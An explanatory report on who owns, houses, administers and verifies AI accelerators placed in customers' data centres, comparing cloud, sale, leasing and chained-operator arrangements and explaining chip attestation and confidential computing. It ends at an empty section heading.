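# AI hardware in customers' data centres: who owns it, who controls it, and how its use is verified

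## What it means to control AI hardware in someone else's building

Customer-hosted AI hardware is AI computing equipment installed in a data centre that the customer owns or leases, rather than one run by the equipment's supplier. Its main components are accelerators, chips that companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon design to do the large volume of simple arithmetic that AI models require. Once these chips are in a customer's building, their owner, the company guarding them, the maintenance staff and the users may all be different, and may be subject to different laws. Determining who controls the hardware then takes some work, and checking from outside where the chips are and what they are doing takes more.

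Five roles recur in these arrangements. The provider supplies the hardware and sometimes continues to own or run it. The host supplies the building, power and cooling, and so has physical access to the chips. The operator installs updates, opens user accounts, schedules work and arranges repairs. A tenant uses the machines for its own work. A verifier, which may be a government, the provider or an independent auditor, checks where the hardware is or how it is used. One company often fills several roles. For example, a bank that buys machines for its own basement and has its own staff run them is host, operator and tenant.

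### From chip to cluster

A server is a computer that holds several accelerators and ordinary processors, memory, storage and network ports. According to NVIDIA, its DGX B300 server has eight accelerators, weighs 168 kg and draws 14.5 kilowatts, roughly as much as eleven average American homes. The server contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network port. An administrator in another city can use the controller to see the server's screen, type on its keyboard and attach storage to it. The controller stays available even when too few power supplies are working for the server to start.

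Servers sit in racks, steel frames about as tall as a person. A cluster is a group of servers on a network fast enough for them to share one job, such as training a single model. NVIDIA's reference design grows in blocks of 64 servers, or 512 accelerators. In Google's Ironwood generation, each tray carries four TPU chips and each rack holds 16 trays, according to ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025*. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a maximum of 9,216 chips in one linked "pod". At 64 chips per rack, a pod of that size takes 144 racks.

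Counting machines can mislead, because one maker's machine holds eight accelerators and another's holds four. Chips also differ in speed, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, an older accelerator. One Ironwood TPU is about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

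### Why chips are easier to govern than software

A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Chips are heavy, expensive and hard to make, which is why much of the policy interest in AI focuses on them. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a 2024 paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, names three properties that make chips useful for governance. Advanced chips are detectable, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them and nobody can buy or run that many without being noticed. They are excludable, because a physical good can be given to one party and withheld from another. They are also quantifiable. Very few companies can make them, so a government has only a short list of firms to regulate.

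AI companies count computing capacity in much the same way. OpenAI reports its capacity in terms of electrical power, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

The argument holds best for big clusters and for chips that have not yet left the seller. A single B300 server weighs 208 kg in its packaging and fits on a pallet. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide to enforcing US export controls, point out that buyers can resell chips, transfer them or build them into larger clusters once they leave the exporter's direct control. The power to exclude others also passes at that point to the party with the chips in its building, which can keep them even from the company that owns them.

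### The ordinary cloud and the customer's facility

This problem hardly arises in the ordinary cloud, where one company owns, houses and runs the chips, and customers reach them over a network through accounts that the company can close. Most AI computing works this way. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A government that wants to know where a cloud chip is, or which customer is renting it, can ask the same company.

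When the same machines are in a customer's facility, control over them is divided. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers such installations as AI Factories. The customer supplies the data centre, decides which accounts may use the machines, and can cut their power. Only AWS staff may operate the infrastructure, but AWS states that they have no way to log in to the underlying servers or read their memory.

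Nvidia has sold accelerators to other companies' data centres for years. In 2026, two cloud companies with their own chips began to follow. Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Alphabet, Google's parent, first delivered TPUs to customers' data centres in the second quarter, but did not name the customers or give the terms. By October, the head of Google Cloud was calling TPU system sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth, according to Haranas (2026) in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Amazon intends to ship Trainium systems to customers from late 2027, and its engineers are now testing the chips in buildings AWS did not construct, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026).

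The volumes may stay modest for a while. Alphabet has signed only a limited number of these contracts and expects most of the revenue in 2027, according to Hardwareluxx's *Amazon plant Verkauf von KI-Chips*. Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that a chip earns more over five or six years in Amazon's own cloud than in a sale. Manufacturing capacity is scarce, so every chip sold leaves one fewer for the cloud, and Amazon expects to review the balance between the two each year or so.

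### Six kinds of control

Legal title is the most familiar form of control, but it can be hard to say who holds it. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners informally, partly because a developer or outside investors may own a cluster jointly with the technology company whose name is on it, and partly because a company may pledge its data centre to lenders as collateral. Title gives the owner the right to sell the machines or take them back when a contract ends. If the machines are abroad, the owner may need a foreign court to enforce that right.

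The host has physical custody of the hardware. Its guards decide who enters, and its electricians can switch everything off. The host can also open a server, tamper with it or remove it. But custody does not automatically let the host use the chips, because that depends on passwords and keys that other people may hold.

The operator administers the machines through the control plane, the software that starts, stops, configures and updates them, as distinct from the workloads they run. Because the management controllers can be reached over a network, the operator may never enter the building.

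A chip's designer also has a less visible form of control because it signs each release of the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs before anything else starts, with a secret key. At start-up, a protected part of the chip (the "root of trust") checks the signature and blocks firmware that fails the check, a process called secure boot. ServeTheHome reports that Ironwood has both a root of trust and secure boot. Selling a chip does not transfer the signing key, so the designer can still decide what firmware runs on hardware it no longer owns. The same protected circuitry can support attestation, which produces a signed record of the chip's identity and software.

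The tenant chooses what work to run, within any limits the operator sets on accounts and schedules. It can also pass its access on to others by subletting or sharing a login.

The last form of control is the legal power to order any of these parties to act, which a government can use without access to the machines. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes two grounds on which a state may claim this power. The territorial principle lets it regulate what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. Both can apply to the same building. In the paper's dataset of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value. These figures are rough, because data collection ended in 2024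 and the researchers could find no operator for about half of the projects. The paper also notes that a legal claim does not guarantee control, because a government's ability to compel a company to hand over data or shut off a user depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and agreements with other states.

A single party can usually stop the machines, but running them takes several parties together. The host can cut the power, and the operator can close the accounts, whereas a working cluster needs electricity, a valid login and firmware that the chips will accept. Someone who says they "control" a cluster may therefore mean only that they can switch it off.

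### An invented site

A hypothetical site illustrates these distinctions. A provider in country A owns 10,000 accelerators, in 1,250 servers of eight. The servers are in the data centre of a host in country B. The tenant is a company that may log in from country C.

If the servers are like the B300, they weigh 210 tonnes and draw about 18 megawatts, as much as 14,000 American homes, before counting cooling, storage and network equipment. At four servers to a rack, they fill 313 racks, each needing 58 kilowatts. If every accelerator matched an Ironwood TPU, the site would hold 23,000 H100-equivalents, a little over 1% of the 1.74 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The site is still big enough to interest a verifier, because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips for multiple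 months.

| Kind of control | Ordinary cloud | Invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | Cloud company | Provider, country A |
| Physical custody | Cloud company | Host, country B |
| Administration | Cloud company | Provider, host or a contractor, depending on the contract |
| Firmware-signing keys | Chip designer, sometimes the cloud company itself | Chip designer, which may be the provider |
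| Choice of work | Customer | Tenant, perhaps from country C |
| Legal power to give orders | The governments of the company's home and of the site, often the same one | Countries A and B, and country C over the tenant |

### Where the chip is, who is using it, and what for

A verifier at this site might be checking any of three things, which people often mix up when they argue about "chip verification". Avellar and Grunewald distinguish end-location (whether the chip is where it is supposed to be), end-user (whether the party that bought it or has access to it is legitimate) and end-use (whether anyone is using its computing power for something prohibited).

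Control can fail over where the servers are, who uses them or what they are used for, even when the other two are in order. Every server may be in its rack in country B while the tenant has sublet its accounts to a firm that nobody vetted. The tenant may be the company it said it was, but have declared a customer-service chatbot while training a large model. Or the tenant and the work may be as declared, but the host may have sent 60 of the servers to a warehouse across the border.

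Ownership, location and use also require different evidence. One proposed way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted computer at a known place, because a signal can travel only so far in a given time. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an advocate of the method stresses that it would reveal nothing about what the customer is doing with the chip. That protects the customer's privacy, but it also means the method would not help a verifier check use. Ownership records can similarly fail to show location. Epoch AI's ownership figures count rented chips under the cloud company and leave out which country the chips are in. A register on that model would list all 10,000 of the invented site's accelerators under the provider in country A, even though none of them are there.

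Verifying how AI hardware is used depends partly on knowing where it is. Baker and colleagues say that verifying rules on large-scale AI means confirming both that declared uses are accurately described and that there are no undeclared ones. The second task requires an account of all the computing in known data centres, and some assurance that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Suppose the tenant at the hypothetical site hands over complete and honest logs for 9,000 of the 10,000 accelerators. The missing 1,000 would fill 125 servers, or about 31 racks. That is below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to oversee, but the combined total from several sites that each lost track of 1,000 would not be.

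## Choosing who owns, houses and runs the hardware

The contract that put servers in a building largely determines whether anyone would notice if 125 of them went missing. Companies now use six arrangements to place accelerators outside the chip designer's own cloud. A provider can run part of its cloud in the customer's building, supply only the software for machines the customer already has, or install a system with no outside connection. A customer can buy the machines or lease them from a company that investors set up to own them. In the sixth arrangement, separate firms supply the money, the building, the staff and the work, each under its own contract with the next.

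Buyers mostly choose based on cost, speed, the availability of spare electricity and the fear that a foreign company might cut them off. Their choice also determines who could later answer a verifier's questions.

### The provider's cloud in the customer's building

AWS AI Factories follow the provider-run model. The customer provides floor space, electricity and a network connection, either in its own data centre or in a co-location facility, where a landlord rents space to several companies. AWS installs and runs the storage, networking and accelerators, which can be its own Trainium chips or Nvidia's. The customer can keep the installation to itself or share it with a "trusted community" of organisations.

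Users reach the machines through the same web console as any other AWS customer. Each installation has a parent Region, one of the areas into which AWS groups its own data centres, and appears in the user's account beside that Region's other sites. Training and model use stay inside the customer's building unless the customer links them to a service in the Region. People can manage access to the chips remotely, so a bank's administrator could let a firm in another country use them without anyone entering the building.

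AWS sells its AI Factory mainly on speed. An organisation that builds its own AI capacity has to raise capital, go through procurement and license models from several developers, which AWS says can take years. AWS quotes three to six months for an AI Factory, but that period starts only when the customer hands over a finished data centre. The saving is therefore largest for an organisation that already has an empty hall and a grid connection. One that still has to find the power could wait much longer before AWS begins.

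Much larger projects have used similar terms. In Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025), AWS and HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, announced plans to "provide, deploy and manage" up to 150,000 accelerators in one facility, 15 times as many as at the invented site. The announcement was joint, and that wording does not show which company will own the chips or which will run them.

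Ownership is also unclear for AI Factories, because AWS's public FAQ does not state who owns the machines. The commercial terms suggest that AWS does, because they are those of a service rather than an equipment sale. Customers reserve capacity, AWS quotes a price after a joint assessment, and a customer who wants newer chips signs an addendum to a private pricing agreement. Amazon also promotes the product as a way to avoid large capital spending on GPUs. Still, a customer should not rely on this inference. The contract should list the equipment and name its owner, because if either company became insolvent, its creditors would want to know who owned the machines.

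The customer gives up the right to run the hardware itself or hire someone else to run it. It can ask AWS to staff the site with people of a particular nationality or security clearance, but they would still take instructions from AWS. AWS leaves expensive machines in another company's building, and the design that keeps AWS staff out of customers' data doesn't prevent the host from removing a server.

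A customer who dislikes these terms can consider other vendors. TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* lists comparable products from Oracle, HPE, Lenovo, Dell and others.

### Google's connected and disconnected versions

Google Distributed Cloud brings Google's cloud software to places the customer controls, and Google sells it in two versions. The connected version runs on hardware the customer already has, according to Tarre (2026), in *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs*. Google manages and updates the software throughout its life. The customer keeps title and custody and does not have to wait for scarce chips, but it lets Google change the software on its machines through a live connection. Google has no say over the machines themselves, which the customer may sell, move or neglect.

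The second version is air-gapped, with no connection to Google Cloud or the public internet, and Google says it cannot shut such a system down remotely. For example, if the government of country A ordered Google to switch off a power company's system in country B during a dispute, Google would have no connection through which to comply.

However, Google's assurance covers only one way of losing the system. Someone still has to bring security updates, spare parts and new models to a disconnected installation, and Google could stop supplying them. Software can also stop without any outside command if a licence or security certificate expires. A customer should therefore ask when both expire, and could test the assurance by leaving a system disconnected for longer than the longest renewal period.

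The air gap protects the customer, but it also means that neither Google nor any government working through Google could remotely stop the tenant from using the machines for something prohibited. A verifier would need to enter the building or find someone inside willing to act.

Not every customer with sovereignty concerns needs to go this far. Tarre reports that in Google's survey of more than 1,400 senior IT leaders, 48% were prioritising infrastructure with data-residency controls, which keep data inside a particular jurisdiction. Google sells such infrastructure, so its survey is weak evidence of how strong demand is. A data-residency rule is easier to satisfy than a demand for independence, because an AI Factory can keep data in the building while staying connected. A customer that fears losing the service altogether has a better reason to accept the work of updating a disconnected system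 by hand.

### Buying the machines

A buyer gets the widest rights over the hardware. The buyer can move the machines, resell them, use them as collateral for a loan and choose who runs them, but also bears the loss when newer chips make them obsolete. The seller gives up rental income and, unless the contract provides for it, any regular knowledge of who is using the chips.

Google's and Amazon's chips are currently hard to buy. Almost all makers of advanced chips depend on Taiwan's TSMC, which allots each a share of its limited output. Google keeps most of its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers. Ghoshal reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has named AI laboratories, financial-market firms and high-performance computing users as possible buyers, but told analysts that Google's first priority was capacity for its own frontier models. But Google seems to be preparing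 for larger sales. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026) reported that building up inventory for TPU sales reduced Alphabet's cash flow in the third quarter.

Amazon is at an earlier stage. Infobae noted at the end of November that the company had published neither prices nor a way to order. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to sell Trainium packaged with the infrastructure needed to deploy it, rather than as separate accelerators. Up to 144 Trainium3 chips fit in one rack, so 10,000 of them would take about 70 racks, compared with 313 for the B300 servers at the invented site. An inspector who expected the wrong kind of machine could badly misjudge how many chips a room holds from its size.

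Amazon earns more in the long run by renting out a chip than by selling it, but its internal organisation favours sales. According to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026), Annapurna Labs, the Amazon unit that designs the chips, sits outside AWS and has its own profit-and-loss account. Annapurna's managers therefore have a reason to sell chips that AWS would rather rent out. Xie, Ahmad and Chu expect Amazon to attract buyers by undercutting competitors who charge large markups.

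The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 chip costs $20,000 to $25,000 and a comparable Nvidia GB200 about $53,000, according to TechSpot. At those prices, 10,000 chips would cost $200–250 million from Amazon or about $530 million from Nvidia, not including the rest of the system.

Some of that saving goes on adapting software, because most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Amazon has released a tool that lets programs written in PyTorch, a common AI framework, run on Trainium without rewriting. Even so, the startup Reactor needed a couple of months, several Amazon employees and a group of AI agents to get one model running, and it still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware. A company that runs a few large models can spread this cost over years of use, but if a host rents machines to many small tenants, each tenant would have to pay for its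 own adaptation.

Some buyers will offer the same chips through their own clouds. From 2027, Oracle will offer TPUs through its cloud and supply the power, cooling and data-centre networking. Oracle and Google did not say in their announcement who would own the chips. *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings*, by Stephen Nellis of Reuters, refers to chip purchases by Oracle, but adds that Oracle did not disclose how it would pay for them and that its customers increasingly cover the cost of chips. A tenant might therefore own TPUs that Oracle houses and runs.

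Google is also working with the investment firm Blackstone on a separate US cloud that will offer TPUs, possibly before Oracle does, according to ServerNews' *Oracle станет первым гиперскейлером, предлагающим Google TPU* (2026). Until recently, a verifier could ask Google about nearly every TPU user. As these clouds open, Oracle and the Blackstone venture will own some of the customer records.

### Leasing chips from a company created to own them

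Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gets computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which have invested in it and compete with it. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned, in the prospectus for its planned share sale, that these suppliers might put their own needs first. To depend on them less, Anthropic has started a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure the land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases the computing equipment for five years.

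Reports give two figures for these leases, $125.2 billion and $161.2 billion. The larger covers all of Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom, the chip company that develops TPUs with Google. The rent is "approximately $161.2 billion excluding interest", according to the prospectus as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The leased capacity began arriving in 2026, and more is due from 2027. The smaller figure is for one five-year lease, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*.

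The $36 billion difference is probably the rent on an earlier batch of chips. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company that bought Google's chips, leased them to Anthropic and has about $35 billion of debt. Rent excluding interest should roughly equal the amount borrowed to buy the chips.

The prospectus describes the leases as being with Broadcom, but the legal owner appears to be a special-purpose vehicle, a company created only to hold particular assets and borrow against them. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged the debt for the earlier batch, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports that another such company, announced in October 2026, is to buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment with money from Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone.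 It will lease the equipment to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027, and use the rent to repay the lenders.

Lenders accept this partly because Broadcom has promised to limit their losses. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover any gap between the resale price of the equipment and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the lenders' recovery to $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion. UA.News puts Broadcom's maximum liability at about $43 billion.

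Broadcom may also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards payments on its $125.2 billion lease, through notes that Broadcom could convert into Anthropic shares. Broadcom would then be Anthropic's supplier, lender and rent guarantor. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that these overlapping roles create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect its access to computing, Reuters reported. The programme makes Anthropic less dependent on three cloud companies but more dependent on Broadcom, and Google still co-designs the chips.

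The vehicle has lenders and a lease but presumably no engineers or data centre, so it has little practical power over the hardware. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune, according to UA.News, that TPUs are harder to lease to a new user than Nvidia's processors because fewer customers have software for them. The most likely takers for repossessed TPUs are therefore companies that already use them, such as Anthropic and Google. With so few alternatives, the vehicle will probably try hard to keep its present tenant.

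It is also unclear who will run the machines. In June, Reuters' *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* cited a report in The Information that Anthropic planned to lease and manage data centres itself and had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements in the United States, totalling over a gigawatt. Forlini reported in October that the partners would manage the sites. The two reports could both be correct if the partners handle power and cooling while Anthropic administers the servers, but they do not make this clear. This matters to a verifier because whoever administers the servers holds the usage logs.

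Broadcom expects to supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware (*Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*). That is nearly 200 times the power draw of the servers at the invented site. Anthropic (2026) has said that the vast majority of this capacity will be in the United States, so the same government will have authority over the site and the tenant for most of these chips.

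### Chains of landlords, operators and tenants

Some deals add a specialist operator between the building's owner and the tenant. Lambda, which rents out Nvidia accelerators, has agreed to supply Anthropic with about $41.3 billion of capacity under a contract running into 2034. Lambda apparently signed the contract before it had secured a site for most of that capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that either company can drop $34.9 billion of the deal if Lambda does not secure the lease on a facility in time.

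Developers with land and power supply the building. Cape Fear Advisors cites a filing by one of them, TeraWulf, that records a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus, to be delivered in 2027 and 2028. Dividing the work this way lets the developer sell its electricity without learning to run AI servers, spares the operator from having to build, and lets the tenant draw on several sites at once. Electricity is scarce enough that some companies with accelerators have had nowhere to plug them in.

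The contracts in a chain often run for different lengths. A twenty-year building lease can span four successive five-year chip leases, so the same hall may hold machines with several owners over its life. An inspector who established who owned the chips in 2028 would have to do so again in 2033, even if the landlord and the tenant had not changed.

Each firm also tends to know only the part of the arrangement it deals with directly. The landlord can see how much power the machines draw but not who has accounts on them. The financier sees whether the rent arrives. The tenant knows what it is running, but may never have visited the building and has no authority over the guards. If a firm asked for something outside its contract, such as a landlord asking for the user list, the others could refuse.

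Outsiders have had to piece these chains together from scattered documents. Cape Fear Advisors found the terms of the vehicle that owns Anthropic's earlier TPUs spread across four other companies' filings. It found a reported $6.8 billion deal between Anthropic and CoreWeave, another specialist operator, in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator. A government could demand the contracts, but it would first have to know which companies to ask.

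When the companies that own, house and run the hardware are in different countries, more governments have authority over the arrangement. According to Forkast, Anthropic has a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta Infra in Norway for 133 megawatts of hydro-powered capacity with Nvidia hardware. In a case like that, Norway has authority over the building and the United States has authority over Anthropic and Nvidia. The chips' owner could be incorporated in a third country.

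### The six arrangements compared

The table gives the usual holder of each kind of control. Individual contracts may differ, particularly on title.

| Arrangement | Legal title | Physical custody | Administration | Firmware-signing keys | Choice of work | Legal power to give orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's cloud in the customer's building (AWS AI Factories) | Probably AWS | Customer or its landlord | AWS only | Amazon for Trainium, Nvidia for its GPUs | Customer | Site's country; United States over AWS |
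| Provider-managed software on the customer's hardware (Google Distributed Cloud, connected) | Customer | Customer or its landlord | Google for the software, customer for the machines | Chip designer | Customer | Site's country; United States over Google |
| Disconnected system (Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped) | Depends on the contract | Customer | People on site | Chip designer, through updates that someone carries in | Customer | Site's country; United States over Google, which has no remote access |
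| Outright sale (TPU systems, and Trainium from late 2027) | Buyer | Buyer or its landlord | Buyer or its contractor | Chip designer | Buyer or its tenants | Site's and buyer's countries; seller's country over future supplies |
| Leased chips in sites the user arranges (Anthropic Direct) | Financing vehicle | Site partner | Tenant or site partner | Chip designer | Tenant | Site's country and each party's home country |
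| Chain of separate firms | Operator or its financier | Site developer | Specialist operator | Chip designer | Tenant | Site's country and each firm's home country |

The firmware column is nearly the same for every arrangement. None gives the customer the signing keys, so even a buyer with a disconnected system depends on the chip's designer for new firmware. The designer's power is limited, though, because machines that already work can keep running on their existing firmware.

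Custody hardly changes either, because in every row somebody other than the chip's designer guards the building where the machines are kept. The options differ mainly in who owns the machines and who administers them. Administration matters more to a verifier because the administrator's control plane shows which machines are running and who has logged in.

### Choosing for the invented site

The right arrangement for the hypothetical site depends on which risks most worry its provider in country A, its host in country B and its tenant, who may be in country C.

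If the host's government mainly fears that country A will cut the machines off, it will want a disconnected system, preferably one that a company in country B has bought outright. The provider would then no longer own the machines or be able to monitor them. It would probably ask for payment in advance, and its own government might not allow the export on those terms.

If money is the main obstacle, leasing spreads the cost. Nellis reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the company's revenue from its newest servers at up to $40 billion per gigawatt. For the site's 18 megawatts, that is up to about $720 million, or $144 million a year over five years, before interest. A financing vehicle could pay for the machines and collect the rent. But if the tenant kept paying, the vehicle might not find out for years that 125 servers had left the building, because its income would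 not change.

The provider-run model fits the site as described with the fewest changes. The tenant would rent space from the host, as an AI Factory customer can in a co-location facility, and the provider would install and operate its own machines there. If 125 servers went offline, the provider would see them drop out of its control plane that day, and as their owner it would have a financial reason to find out why. However, it would need the host's permission to inspect the site, and someone in the building would have to tell it whether the servers had been removed or had only lost power.

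If the three parties choose that model, their contract should list the servers and name the provider as their owner. The host should acknowledge in writing that the servers are not its property, so that the host's creditors cannot claim them. The provider needs a right of entry that does not depend on the tenant's goodwill. The tenant and the provider should also agree who may open accounts for users in country C, since an administrator could do that from anywhere without the host seeing it.

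## Keeping control while the machines run

A right of entry lets the provider inspect the site occasionally, but the host's guards decide who reaches the servers the rest of the time. AWS protects its own data centres with professional guards, video surveillance and intrusion detection, and staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the machine floor, according to its *Nitro System security in context*. For Outposts, which places AWS racks in customers' buildings, AWS makes the customer responsible for physical security. A provider that relies on the customer for physical security has to build as much control as it can into the hardware and pay attention to who works near it.

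### A secret key and a checked start-up

The provider first needs to recognise its own machines from a distance. Nvidia publishes few details of how its H100 makes this possible, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked it out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by tracing the traffic between the chip and its drivers. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different secret number, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on each chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only one security processor inside the chip can read it.

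The chip signs messages with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret key. Nvidia also issues a certificate for each chip, which confirms that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

Secure boot blocks firmware that lacks Nvidia's signature. It starts with code in read-only memory that nobody can alter. This code checks the next piece of firmware, which checks the piece after it, and so on until the chip is ready for work.

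A valid signature shows that the firmware came from Nvidia, but not which release it is. The chip therefore also measures each component it loads by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the original. It then combines some of these measurements with its fused secret to produce a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign reports about itself.

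AWS applies the same idea to whole servers. In its Nitro System, which AI Factories use, each server contains a small separate computer called the Nitro Controller, which starts first. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that the Controller checks its own firmware, then the rest of the server's, before letting the main processors start. If the Controller's firmware has changed, it cannot decrypt the data it needs to continue, and AWS takes the server out of service.

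### One attestation exchange

These checks happen inside the building, so the provider needs evidence it can examine elsewhere, which attestation supplies. Intel, which makes processors and runs its own attestation service, distinguishes the attester (the machine giving evidence), the verifier (whoever checks the evidence) and the relying party (whoever acts on the result). Suppose the invented site uses Nvidia chips, and the provider in country A wants to check one of its 10,000 accelerators. The provider is the relying party and runs the verifier's software itself.

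1. The verifier sends the accelerator a random number, called a nonce. Nobody could have known the number in advance, so a reply saved from last month would not match.
2. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, leading from the chip's attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the machine's copy, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
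3. The accelerator returns a signed report. It contains 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the firmware and driver. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce.
4. The verifier fetches Nvidia's signed list of expected values for those versions and compares them with the report. If any measurement differs, the chip fails.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the entries in the result, including the hardware model, the device's identifier, whether secure boot is on, and whether the reference files match the installed versions. Checking the whole site would mean comparing 640,000 measurement records, which ordinary computers could do every night.

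| Question about the accelerator | What a passed check establishes |
|---|---|
| Is it a genuine Nvidia chip? | Yes, provided Nvidia's own keys are safe |
| Is it the same chip as last month? | Yes, because each chip has its own key |
| Does it have approved firmware? | Yes, at the time of the measurement |
| Is it in country B? | Nothing |
| Who is logged in? | Nothing |
| What is it computing? | Nothing, because the measurements cover firmware, driver and settings |

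Attestation can be used to count chips because each chip has its own key and cannot sign for another. If 10,000 different chips respond, 10,000 chips are running somewhere. If the host removed 125 servers and left them switched off, 1,000 chips would fail to respond. But if the host reconnected those servers in a warehouse across the border, they could still pass every check in the table. Detecting the move would take other evidence, such as the timing of their replies.

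Processors from Intel and AMD can measure the software that a tenant loads when its virtual machine starts. A verifier who recognises the measurement knows which program the tenant started with. But the same standard training program can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one, depending on the data and instructions the tenant supplies later.

All of this evidence depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer. Nvidia makes the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the expected values and decides which certificates to revoke. This is convenient for a provider that already trusts Nvidia, but it may be unacceptable to two rival governments checking each other. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into chips.

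### Keeping the tenant's data from the operator

The tenant worries instead that whoever runs or houses the machine will read the tenant's data. On a shared server, a program called the hypervisor creates virtual machines for different tenants and can normally read and write all of their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's protective technology, notes that cloud companies respond with background checks, access audits and divided networks. Those measures discourage staff from looking at a tenant's data but don't make it technically impossible.

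Confidential computing prevents the hypervisor from seeing what a tenant is doing in a virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and detects attempts to tamper with it. The hypervisor can still start, schedule and stop the virtual machine.

Accelerators complicate this because they must work on unencrypted data. Nvidia's system encrypts data on the processor's side, passes it through memory that the host may be able to see, and decrypts it on the GPU, inside a protected region of the GPU's own memory. A firewall keeps the host out of that region and hides most of the GPU's control registers, which hold the settings administrators normally use to manage it. When Gu and colleagues tried to read the registers of an H100 from outside, 7.94% returned a value with the protection off and 0.02% with it on. They asked Nvidia what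 the registers that were still readable do.

On the H100 system tested, the protection worked for only one GPU at a time, so it was of little use for a model spread over several. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt the links between them. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the prompts, the generated text and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) then stay protected throughout. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds, so a tenant can refuse to send data to a machine that fails attestation.

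Large companies already rely on this technology in data centres they do not run. Apple runs part of Private Cloud Compute, its service for handling AI requests from its devices, on Google's infrastructure. Google Cloud reports that the service uses Intel's confidential computing and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs to protect data during processing. Google Cloud also describes offering Google's Gemini models in customers' data centres, on Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. In that case the customer hosts the hardware, and the technology protects Google's model weights.

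Buyers of Google's own chips may have to wait for comparable features. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the TPU 8tx as optimised for "secure and confidential inference" (inference means running trained models), but lists the chip as coming soon.

Confidential computing does not guarantee service, since whoever controls the host machine can stop the work at any time. It also does not fully remove the need to trust the cloud company. *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential virtual machines, concludes that public clouds have not achieved the promised independence from the provider. One reason is that customers often cannot supply the virtual firmware that starts their machines, and so run the provider's. A tenant worried about a foreign government's demands for data should therefore ask who wrote that firmware and whether outsiders can inspect it.

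### AWS's machines without a log-in

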